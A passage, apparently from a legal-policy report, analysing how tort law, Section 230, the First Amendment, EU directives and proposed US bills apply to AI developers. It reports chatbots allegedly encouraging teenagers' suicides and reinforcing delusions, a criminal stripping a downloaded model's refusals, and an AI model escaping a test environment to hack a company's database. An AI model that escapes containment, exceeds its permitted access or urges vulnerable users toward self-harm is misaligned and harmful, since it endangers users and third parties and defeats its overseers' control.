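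Courts are also reluctant to treat ideas as products. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by two mushroom pickers who became critically ill after relying on an encyclopedia. The judges reasoned that the printed book was a product but the information in it was not. They contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools, and suggested that software that fails to do its job might be similar to the charts. A chatbot has features of both a book and a technical tool. It supplies information, but the company also designs how it responds, remembers users and keeps them talking.

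In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* in May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando, Florida, held that the Character.AI chatbot app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. A claim that the company failed to check users' ages fits the description of a defect fairly well. A claim about a particular sentence the chatbot wrote is harder to classify, because the sentence is an expression but may also result from how the company trained the model.

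In *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, a note on the ruling, the law firm Morrison Foerster expected claimants' lawyers to keep pressing the argument. But Conway is a trial judge, and other courts do not have to follow her. Even if they all did, Ramakrishnan points out, product liability would not cover many harms from models that are used internally, stolen, or given away.

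A separate kind of strict liability applies to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a town. Courts consider how large the risk is, whether reasonable care can reduce it, how common the activity is and how much it benefits society. Few companies develop frontier models and the risks could be very large, so van der Merwe and colleagues thought the category could conceivably cover frontier AI development. They noted that courts rarely extend the category, and usually do not apply it to a manufacturer once a dangerous object has left the manufacturer's control. Legislators could change this, and several proposals would do so.

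### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from many lawsuits over content that other people provide. If a user defames someone on a social network, the victim can generally sue the user but not the network. The protection still has force. Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* reports that in September 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed a proposed class action over fraudulent cryptocurrency apps that other people had made and Google's app store had carried, although the claimants could amend it.

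Section 230 does not protect a company that helped create the content at issue, even in part, and a developer's model composes a chatbot's answer word by word. The developer could reply that the model learned from other people's writing and was responding to a user's prompt. This defence is stronger when the chatbot quotes a web page than when it offers its own advice. At a Supreme Court hearing in February 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that the statute might not cover AI-generated content, but the court decided that case without ruling on the statute. Higher courts do not appear to have settled the question since.

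Claimants can also try to avoid Section 230 by suing over a service's design. Bloomberg Law's *California's TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (February 2026) reported a tentative ruling that the statute did not block California's claims about features that keep children scrolling. Those claims were about how TikTok built its service, regardless of what the videos contained. Lawyers suing chatbot companies make similar arguments about features that encourage long conversations.

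Companies have relied more on the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. In *Garcia*, Character Technologies argued that the Constitution bars tort claims against media and technology companies over allegedly harmful speech, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). Courts have accepted such arguments about older media. In 1988 a California appeals court rejected a claim that an Ozzy Osbourne song had caused a young man's suicide.

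The defence does not depend on whether a machine can have rights, because users have a right to receive information, and Conway allowed Character Technologies to raise that right on their behalf. But she was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the model's output was speech. Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports the worry that if chatbot output had no protection, a government could dictate what chatbots say about gender or marriage. It also compares the lawsuits to a 2011 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a California law on violent video games.

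That is a good reason to protect chatbot output from political control, but it does not justify immunity for every harmful answer. Human speakers can be liable for defamation and fraud, and the First Amendment does not generally protect speech that is part of a crime. A court could also require age checks without deciding which opinions a chatbot may express.

### A chatbot linked to a user's suicide

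Sewell Setzer began using Character.AI in April 2023, shortly after he turned 14, and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google. She alleged that the app had drawn him into intense and sexualised relationships with characters that presented themselves as real people, and that his mental health had severely declined as a result.

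Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed, including negligence and product liability. As The Dispatch explains, a judge at this stage assumes that the claimant's allegations are true and asks whether the claimant could win. Conway therefore did not decide whether the app was defective or whether it caused Setzer's death.

Conway also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. The complaint alleged that Google employees had raised concerns about an earlier version of the technology, and that Google decided in 2021 not to release it. She thought this could support an inference that Google knew the later product was defective. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, objects that the court could not yet consider evidence from Google about any corrective steps after 2021. This matters for safety testing because a company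 that identifies a danger and holds back a product could later have that caution used as evidence against it.

Law360's *E.S. et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* reports that in January 2026 the two companies agreed to settle lawsuits over harm to young users, including two suicides, so no jury heard the case. Settlements can compensate families years earlier than a trial would, but they leave the legal questions open. Van der Merwe and colleagues had predicted this problem, noting that the vast majority of viable tort claims settle before judgment.

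The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, filed the first such suit against OpenAI that August. In *Raine v. OpenAI* they allege that ChatGPT isolated their son from his family and became his "suicide coach", as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) puts it. They also claim that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT had refused many of his questions about self-harm and had directed him more than 100 times to crisis hotlines and people he trusted, according to AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*.

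Both accounts could be partly true. A chatbot might recommend a hotline many times and still say something very harmful in another conversation, so a jury would need to see the exchanges in context. The jury would also have to decide whether Raine would probably have lived if OpenAI had taken more care, which is hard to judge because he was already in distress. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a person's own act, which breaks the legal link to someone else's earlier carelessness, but they make exceptions. OpenAI's hotline messages help show that it took some care, but they also show that it could foresee the danger.

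In February 2026 a California court coordinated *Raine* and 11 other cases so that one judge in San Francisco could manage them. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the main allegations are that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. The coordination order did not decide whether these allegations were true. There appears to have been no verdict or ruling on the merits of *Raine* by early December 2026.

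According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), five of the first eight coordinated cases concerned deaths, and only two of the people who died were under 18. Four cases rely on negligence per se, citing a California law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. The word "deliberately" makes this claim difficult to establish, because the claimants must connect a model's words to a company that presumably did not want anyone to die.

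Claimants need not be users or their families. One lawsuit concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself after conversations with ChatGPT. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause the case to wait for related proceedings in state court. The ruling concerned which court should hear the dispute and did not address OpenAI's responsibility.

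A rule that made developers liable for every suicide involving a chatbot would go too far. Ramakrishnan imagines a lawyer who truthfully tells a model that he is researching AI liability, asks factual questions and later uses the answers to end his life. The model's information contributed to his death, but the developer may have had no reason to prevent the conversation. The case is very different when a chatbot urges a distressed child to die. Negligence law can distinguish between the two cases based on what the developer should have anticipated.

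On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general also filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Many of the claims resemble those that states brought against Meta over social media, which led to a settlement in August. States can often rely on consumer protection statutes, so they may not need to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death.

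### A criminal who misuses a downloadable model

Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights after brief testing. A criminal downloads them, trains the model to stop refusing requests, and uses it to write a program that destroys hospitals' patient records. The hospitals cannot find the criminal, so they sue the developer.

The developer would first argue that it owed the hospitals no duty of care. Courts sometimes limit this duty in order to protect ordinary business. Car dealers, for example, do not have to check whether their customers have valid driving licences. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, argued in 2024 that liability should attach only to specific products, not to the models they are built on. Ramakrishnan rejects a complete exemption, but agrees that some misuse should not lead to liability. He doubts that any court would blame the developer if a model taught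 programming so well that a beginner learned enough to rob someone's cryptocurrency wallet.

The hospitals' claim is stronger because the developer released a model with a dangerous ability it had barely tested for. Van der Merwe and colleagues considered a similar case and thought it plausible that the developer would be liable. In their version, the attacker could not have succeeded without the model, or if the model had included reasonably effective safeguards.

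The developer would also argue that the criminal's decision broke the chain of proximate cause. Under the modern approach, someone else's misconduct usually defeats a claim only if the defendant could not have foreseen it. AI companies have weakened this defense by publishing warnings about misuse. OpenAI, for instance, reported in June 2026 that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. If someone used that model for such an attack, the company could hardly say it had never considered the possibility. But judges interpret foreseeability flexibly, and some courts have protected gun manufacturers even from claims over foreseeable misuse. Courts in different states may well reach different answers for AI.

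Factual cause may be even harder to prove. In the invented trial with 200 novices, 10 out of 100 succeeded without the model and 14 out of 100 with it. If those rates also applied to criminals, only 4 of every 14 successful attacks using the model, or 29%, would have failed without it. A victim with no other evidence could not show that the model was more likely than not the cause. The statistics alone would favour the victim only if the success rate with the model were above 20 in 100, double the rate without it. Police might find better evidence on the criminal's computer, but the developer could still argue that another free model would have worked just as well.

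Downloadable models make such evidence scarcer, because the developer has no record of what people do with their copies. A company that hosts its own model has conversation logs, which can help a victim prove a claim and prevent harm. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. According to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, a San Francisco judge ordered the company to keep the man's account blocked and give her lawyers his chat logs. The order was a rare case of a court acting before the feared harm occurred, but it did not establish that OpenAI was liable. If the man had been using a downloaded model, the developer could not have blocked his access this way.

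A pending case may clarify what a hosting company must do about dangerous users. A woman sued OpenAI in federal court in Florida, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn. Since 1976, therapists in California have had a duty to take reasonable steps to protect an identifiable person whom a patient threatens. Extending that duty to chatbot companies would be a large step, because a company with hundreds of millions of users does not know them the way a therapist knows a patient.

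The hospitals would probably gain little from product liability, because the developer gave the weights away and the criminal removed the safeguards. Their best argument on negligence would be that the developer could have released the model more safely. In April 2026 Anthropic delayed the public release of a model that was very good at finding security flaws, and first gave access to selected organisations, including some that run critical infrastructure. A claimant could cite this as evidence that a gradual release was practical. The developer could answer that withholding weights also disadvantages researchers and smaller companies.

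### A model that breaks into a company during a test

In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a closed test environment and hacked a database belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two years earlier, van der Merwe and colleagues had imagined a model writing a computer worm during a test, and the worm escaping and damaging millions of machines. They thought the developer could be liable for failing to contain the worm. No court appears to have ruled on a real case of this kind.

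Breach would be easier to prove here than in the hospitals' case, because the developer chose the task, ran the computers and controlled their connection to the internet. A claimant could ask why the company had not isolated the test completely or watched it closely enough to stop it. Isolation can cost little compared with the damage from an intrusion, in which case the Hand formula would favour the claimant. The developer might reply that some tests need an internet connection to be realistic, but it would then have to explain what other precautions it took.

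Causation would also be simpler to prove, because no criminal acted between the developer and the victim, and both companies' computer logs could show what the model did. A developer that tests a model for hacking ability already suspects the model might have it, so the developer would struggle to argue that an escape was unforeseeable, especially after July 2026. In California, a 2025 statute also prevents defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence.

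The greater obstacle may be that negligence law often gives no compensation for financial loss. If the model reads confidential files without damaging anything, and the victim spends $2 million investigating the intrusion, replacing passwords and reassuring customers, the loss is mainly financial. The victim would have a much better claim if the model had destroyed equipment. Courts disagree about whether deleted data count as damaged property.

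A person who deliberately broke into the same database could be liable under anti-hacking law. That law generally requires intent, and the developer did not intend the break-in. The model may have carried it out through dozens of planned steps, but it cannot be sued because it is not a legal person. Employers are often liable for wrongs that their employees commit at work, but no settled rule treats a model as an employee. Ramakrishnan would have courts close this gap by recognising a duty in negligence law to guard against AI behaviour that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it.

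Product liability would not help the victim, since the developer had not sold or supplied the model to anyone. Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities fits somewhat better here than it does for a released model, because the developer still had possession of the dangerous system. A court would still have to decide that testing such a model is more like storing explosives than like ordinary software development, and the victim's losses might again be of a kind the doctrine does not cover.

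In October 2024, the American Law Institute, an influential legal organisation, approved *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a project to derive principles from existing tort law. Ramakrishnan is working on it. The principles may give courts some guidance, but judges would be free to ignore them and could apply them only to cases that reach court. A developer and a company that its model has hacked may both prefer to settle privately, particularly if a trial would reveal how the model escaped and how it breached the company's systems.

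## Proposals to widen developer liability

A person harmed by an AI model can lose in court because the developer is immune, the plaintiff cannot obtain the evidence, the court decides that the model is not a product, or the developer took reasonable care. Legislators and scholars have proposed ways to remove each of these obstacles. The European Union has gone furthest, with product liability rules that cover software and apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Members of the US Congress have introduced several bills, but none has passed.

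Judges could make some of the same changes, but only in the cases that reach them. In a statement to US senators, the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, warned that courts "may be slow to respond" and that existing law would do too little to deter criminal misuse of AI.

### Removing immunity

In June 2023 Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. Section 230 shields online services from liability for content that other people provide. The bill would have removed that protection against civil claims and state prosecutions if the conduct at issue involved the service's use or provision of generative AI.

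The bill would have removed a defence without creating a new claim, so a parent suing a chatbot company would still have had to prove negligence or a defect. Section 230 may not protect a chatbot's output anyway, so the bill's main benefit would have been to settle a question that companies could otherwise spend months litigating. It could not have removed the First Amendment defence, which companies have relied on more.

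Its wording was also broad. If a person writes a defamatory post and a social network's AI tool corrects the spelling, a claim over the post arguably "involves" generative AI, even though the person wrote the defamatory statement. A narrower exception could cover only what the model contributed.

Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent in December 2023, but Senator Ted Cruz objected, and the bill expired with that Congress in January 2025. Senator Marsha Blackburn released a much broader draft bill in March 2026. PYMNTS reports that it would phase out Section 230 altogether, which would also expose ordinary websites to claims over their users' posts.

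### Helping claimants prove their case

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022. Claimants would still have had to show that someone was at fault under national law, but the directive would have made this easier.

The first was access to evidence, which European courts generally give claimants less readily than American courts do. The procedure applied to systems that the AI Act would classify as high-risk:

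1. The injured person asks the company that provides or uses the system for the relevant evidence.
2. If the company refuses, the person goes to court with enough facts to make a claim plausible.
3. The court orders the company to disclose what is necessary and proportionate, while protecting trade secrets.
4. If the company disobeys, the court presumes that it breached the duty of care in question, unless the company proves otherwise.

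The second was a presumption that the defendant's fault had caused the system's output. To benefit from it, a claimant had to show that the defendant had breached a duty meant to prevent that kind of damage, that the breach had probably influenced the output, and that the output had led to the damage.

Suppose a hiring tool gives a qualified applicant a low score. If she shows that its developer trained it on data that broke the AI Act's quality rules, that the bad data probably affected her score, and that the score led to her rejection, the court would presume that the bad data caused the low score. She would not have to trace the error through millions of calculations. The developer could rebut the presumption by retraining the tool on better data and showing that she still scored badly.

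The presumption did not apply to a high-risk system if the claimant could reasonably get the evidence and expertise to prove the link herself. For other systems, it applied only if the court found that proving the link would be excessively difficult. It would also have done little for the victim of a criminal who used a chatbot to make a pathogen, because the directive still required the victim to prove that the criminal needed the chatbot's answers, which is the main difficulty in such a case.

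In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not foresee an agreement, and it formally withdrew it that October. Axel Voss, who was leading work on the directive in the European Parliament, objected that this would leave a patchwork of 27 national legal systems. The withdrawal matters most for people like the rejected applicant, because the EU's other liability reform does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss.

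### Treating software as a product

The revised Product Liability Directive became EU law in late 2024, replacing a directive from 1985. A manufacturer has to pay for damage caused by a defective product even if it took every reasonable precaution. The new directive also classifies software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or the customer uses it over the internet. American courts have left that question open.

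Information still does not count as a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled against a reader who had followed an Austrian newspaper's advice to leave grated horseradish on her foot for two to five hours, when the author had meant minutes. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot company could cite that case, but a court could well decide differently because the chatbot's advice comes from software the company designed.

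The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who publishes a small model is not liable under it, but a company that builds that model into a product it sells becomes responsible for defects in the model. It is less clear whether a large company acts commercially when it gives away a model's weights to promote its other services.

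A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how people will foreseeably use the product, whether it can learn after its release, and how well it resists cyberattacks. A product is not defective just because someone later makes a better one.

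Claimants can rely on several presumptions, all of which the manufacturer can rebut.

| What the claimant establishes | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer did not disclose evidence it had to disclose | A defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use | A defect |
| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | A causal link |
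| Proof is excessively difficult, for instance because the technology is complex, but a defect or a causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The last of these presumptions could matter most for AI. Courts in some European countries require claimants to prove their case to near certainty, so it is a substantial change to let them win by showing that a defect is likely.

The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, except property used only for professional purposes, and the destruction of data, except data with any professional use. The 1985 directive let countries cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries, but the new one does not. The parents of a teenager who died after long conversations with a chatbot could use the directive if they could show that the chatbot was defective.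 Only people can claim, not companies, so Hugging Face could not have used it after the 2026 hack. Nor could the hospitals whose patient records a criminal destroyed, although a patient injured as a result might have a claim.

Manufacturers keep some defences. They can argue that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale, but this fails if the defect came from a later update under their control or from a missing security update. They can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although countries may restrict this defence. A frontier developer might use it when a model turns out to have an ability that no available test could detect. The defence depends on the state of science rather than the developer's own knowledge, so it would not protect a developer that missed a defect because it skipped an available test.

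The directive is tougher on developers than American law is when criminals misuse their products. If a hacker exploits a security defect, the crime does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. In many US states, the developer could argue that the crime broke the chain of causation.

Models on the market by 9 December 2026 stay under the old rules unless their developers substantially modify them. Leading developers often replace their best models within a year, so the new rules should soon cover most of the important ones. But a directive takes effect through national laws, which member states had to pass by the same date. Germany's government approved its bill in December 2025. In a country that misses the deadline, victims generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. They have to rely on the older national law, which judges must interpret in line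 with the directive as far as possible.

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published a similar proposal as a model bill for state legislatures. The *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026) starts from the finding that product liability law was written for physical goods and has produced inconsistent results for software. The developer would count as the manufacturer of its model unless someone else altered the model substantially and unforeseeably, according to the institute's summary (Future of Life Institute, 2026). The bill would also give courts a list of factors for deciding whether a model is defective, including its mechanisms for human control.

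### The case for strict liability

All the product liability rules above still require a defect. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, would go further and make frontier developers strictly liable, so that a victim would not have to prove either carelessness or a defect. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, builds the argument in steps:

- Companies that do not pay for the harm they cause will take too many risks.
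- Negligence law does not fully correct this, because courts ask only about narrow precautions. When a driver hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether the driver needed such a large car.
- With frontier AI, the wider question is the important one. Nobody knows how to make these models reliably safe, so a company can follow every best practice and still release something dangerous. The responsible choice may be to wait.
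- The law already applies strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, and should treat frontier development in the same way.
- Developers understand their models better than regulators do, and strict liability gives them a reason to use that knowledge.

The second step is the most open to dispute. In principle, a jury can decide that releasing a model at all was unreasonable, and van der Merwe and colleagues thought a developer could plausibly be negligent for releasing a barely tested model with a dangerous ability. But a claimant usually has to name a specific precaution the developer should have taken, which is difficult when experts do not know of one.

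Weil's third step was a reply to Anthropic. In a 2024 letter about California's SB 1047, the company proposed that a developer should share liability for a catastrophe if its safety plan fell short of best practices and that shortfall materially contributed to the catastrophe. Weil objected that best practices in a young field may not be good enough, so a developer could meet that standard and leave victims uncompensated.

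The earlier example of the $150 million tests shows what strict liability would change. Skipping the tests was not negligent, because they would have prevented only $100 million of expected harm. Suppose also that the tests would have cut the chance of the $10 billion disaster from 3% to 2%, and that the developer could pay for the disaster in full.

| Developer's expected cost, in millions of dollars | Negligence | Strict liability |
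|---|---|---|
| Release without the tests | 0 | 300 |
| Run the tests, then release | 150 | 350 |
| Do not release | 0 | 0 |

Strict liability does not make the developer run the tests, because they would still cost more than they save. But the developer would have to pay the victims if the disaster happened, so it has to count their losses when deciding whether to release the model. A developer that expected to earn $280 million from the model would release it under negligence law but not under strict liability.

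Strict liability also gives the developer more reason to invent better precautions. If its researchers found a way to run the same tests for $60 million, the expected cost of a release under strict liability would fall from $300 million to $260 million, and the model would become profitable. Under negligence law, the discovery would only hurt the company. The tests would now cost less than the harm they prevent, so skipping them would be negligent, and the developer would have to spend $60 million where it previously spent nothing. This may be the best argument for strict liability in a field where most of the useful precautions do not yet exist.

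### Objections to strict liability

Critics can reply that developing AI is not abnormally dangerous. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, nearly always without serious harm, whereas every dynamite blast is dangerous. But very few companies train frontier models, and METR judged the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July 2026 models to be low mainly because the models' abilities were limited. The comparison with dynamite may therefore suit future models better than current ones.

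Strict liability for dangerous activities covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous. A demolition company is not strictly liable to someone who trips over a crate of explosives, and a developer would not be strictly liable for a chatbot's bad tax advice. Victims must also still prove causation. In the hypothetical trial with 200 novices, only 4 of every 14 successful attacks depended on the model, so a victim with no other evidence would still lose.

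A second strict liability proposal, published by the Future of Life Institute (2026) in the same month as its product liability bill, would treat frontier development as an "ultra-hazardous activity" only when a model causes catastrophic harm. Only the developer would be liable. Limiting the rule to catastrophes answers the objection that most uses of AI are harmless. But the cut-off is arbitrary, because the victims of an accident slightly below the threshold would still have to prove negligence or a defect.

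The objection about innovation is harder to answer. Weil argues that if a model's benefits exceed its risks, the developer and its customers should be willing to pay for those risks, through higher prices if necessary. That is true only if the developer can charge for most of the benefits. Suppose the model expected to earn $280 million would also bring $100 million of benefits to people who never pay for it, such as students who learn from its published research. Society would gain $380 million and lose $300 million in expected harm, so the release would be worthwhile, but a strictly liable developer would cancel it.

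A government could solve this by paying for the wider benefits, for example through research grants or prizes. Weil suggests such subsidies for safety research, which he agrees companies will underfund even if they have to pay for all the harm they cause. In theory, subsidies are better than exempting companies from liability, because an exemption is worth most to the developers with the most dangerous models. But a legislature might impose liability and never fund the subsidies. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how much of AI's value developers fail to capture, which nobody has measured well.

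One objection to wider developer liability is that another party could sometimes prevent the harm more cheaply. A hospital can keep backups of its records, and a bank can decide not to let an AI agent move money without approval. If the developer had to pay for everything, hospitals and banks would have less reason to be careful. Courts already partly address this problem by reducing the damages of careless victims. The developer can also require its business customers to take precautions as a condition of using the model. The objection is a good reason to exclude losses that a deployer suffers through its own choices. It is much weaker when the victims have no connection to the model's use, because people who catch an engineered disease, for example, could have done little to avoid it.

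The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill would hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly liable. A victim could recover the full amount from any of them, and they would then split the cost according to their share in causing the harm. The bill would also void contracts in which a frontier developer shifts its liability onto others. This would protect small companies with little bargaining power, but it would also stop a developer from transferring liability to a large bank that is better able to control the risk.

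These objections apply together to open release. A company that publishes a model's weights earns little from each user, cannot monitor misuse and cannot recall the model. Weil thinks the company could plausibly be liable even for harm done with a modified copy. Faced with unlimited liability and almost no revenue, many companies would probably stop publishing their most capable models. That would be the right result if a model could help someone start a pandemic, but a serious loss if the danger were small, because most of the benefits go to researchers and competitors who pay nothing. Limiting strict liability to frontier models and catastrophic harm would leave most open models unaffected, but it would still discourage the open release of frontier models whose risks are uncertain.

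Developers could also move abroad. A foreign company would still be liable for harming Americans, but an American court may be unable to collect damages from a company with no assets in the United States. Weil proposes treaties under which countries would enforce one another's judgments.

### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley introduced the most detailed federal liability bill on 29 September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products and let victims sue in federal court, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*. Durbin previewed the bill at a hearing where three parents described how chatbots had harmed their children. Its supporters include child safety groups and the American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group whose members would benefit from more lawsuits.

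The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* offers a claimant four ways to win against a developer:

- the developer did not take reasonable care in designing the system;
- it did not take reasonable care to give adequate instructions or warnings;
- the system did not live up to an express promise;
- the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when people used it, or misused it in a foreseeable way.

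Under the fourth route, the developer would be strictly liable even if it had "exercised all possible care". The claimant would still have to prove a defect, so this is strict product liability rather than Weil's rule. The bill does not make clear what counts as a defect. It gives detailed tests for defective design, such as whether a reasonable alternative would have been safer, but attaches them to the first route, which concerns carelessness. Courts would have to decide whether they also apply to the fourth.

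The bill would also define a system's design to include "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer could not argue that a dangerous ability was never part of the design. It would count financial loss, damage to reputation and emotional distress as harm, which would help many of the victims who Ramakrishnan thinks have no remedy under negligence law. A court could infer a defect from the accident itself if such accidents ordinarily result from defects. Breaking a safety law would make a product defective, but obeying one would not be a complete defence.

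Deployers would be liable as developers if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. Otherwise, a court would have to release the deployer from the case if the developer was before the court and able to pay. If the developer was bankrupt or outside the court's jurisdiction, the victim could recover from the deployer instead. This protects victims, but a small business could have to pay for a failed AI company's mistakes. Foreign developers would have to name a representative in the United States to receive lawsuits.

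The bill would apply to far more than frontier models, and a start-up would face the same rules as OpenAI. Its definition of an AI system covers any software that uses algorithms to help make predictions or decisions, which could include a spam filter or a route planner.

The AI LEAD Act might not have helped after the 2026 hacking incidents. Its tests for most defects apply at the time of "sale or distribution", and a model that escapes during an internal test has not been sold or distributed. The section on who can sue lists individuals, groups of individuals and attorneys general, but not companies, although the bill's headings refer to harm to businesses.

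wtfvote.us' *AI LEAD Act*, a bill-tracking page, shows that the Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee on the day of its introduction and records no later action. Senators Peter Welch and Angus King became cosponsors in March 2026.

### The bills after the 2026 hacking incidents

A year later, Hawley proposed a second bill, aimed at AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. He planned to make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The bill would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to both. He and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, had introduced it by 1 October (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

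Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so it is harder to prove than negligence. A developer that connected a test computer to the internet by mistake might be only negligent. A developer that had seen an earlier model escape and left the same connection open would more likely count as reckless. A company could therefore avoid liability under this standard until it repeated an accident.

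Paul Ohm, a Georgetown University law professor, told Hawley's subcommittee on 30 September that anti-hacking laws may require proof of intent, a standard legislators wrote with human offenders in mind. He thought existing tort law could hold companies accountable in many cases, but also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. Most Republicans on the subcommittee were more worried about falling behind China.

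A week later, Democratic Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, according to the Targeted News Service. The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm caused by AI agents (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). That matters because the victim of a rogue agent may have no contract with the developer and may never have used its products. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* notes that the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework for catastrophic AI risks the same day.

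Blackburn's March 2026 draft, the Trump America AI Act, is broader than either. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes a duty for developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Liability | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Durbin and Hawley | Developers, for careless design or warnings, broken promises and, regardless of care, defective products | Introduced September 2025; no recorded vote |
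| Trump America AI Act | Blackburn | Developers and deployers, for not preventing foreseeable harm | Discussion draft |
| Bill on AI agents and hacking | Hawley and Murphy | Developers for reckless design, users for reckless deployment, and criminal penalties for hacking | Introduced; no known vote |
| CLAIM Act | Trahan | Developers, for harm their AI agents cause to third parties | Discussion draft |

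In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) reports that two of President Trump's officials, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, want developers to be financially responsible for safety but argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules. The legal experts Eastland consulted doubted that those laws were strong enough, and pointed out that few precedents show how to divide responsibility between a developer and a user who instructs the model.

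Like the federal testing bill, these bills will expire in January unless they pass. Durbin is retiring from the Senate, so the AI LEAD Act will need a new lead sponsor. The next Congress may be more receptive. Democrats won both chambers in November and are preparing bills on company liability and independent testing, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). They would still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

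## Harms too large for a developer to pay for

Suppose a company can pay at most $10 billion in damages and releases a model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion, but the company expects to pay only 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million. A safeguard that halved the risk would prevent $5 billion of expected harm but save the company just $50 million. If the safeguard cost $60 million, the company would have no financial reason to install it.

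A defendant is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages a court would award. Even a large company can be in this position after a catastrophe. In an interview with Filan, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil estimated that insurance policies top out at around $10 billion. That would cover about 1,000 deaths at the $10 million per life that US regulators use in cost-benefit analysis. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, put the direct health losses from COVID-19 in the United States at more than $10 trillion.

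If a disaster is large enough to bankrupt a company, an even larger one costs the company nothing extra. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law handles this problem better than strict liability, because a developer that takes enough care can avoid liability entirely. In one of his examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets faces a possible disaster costing $200 billion and can choose among three sets of safeguards.

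| Safeguards (costs in millions of dollars) | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected harm | Developer's expected total if strictly liable | Developer's total if a court accepts the safeguards as reasonable care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,000 | 60 | 10 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,000 | 75 | 50 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 200 | 205 | 200 |

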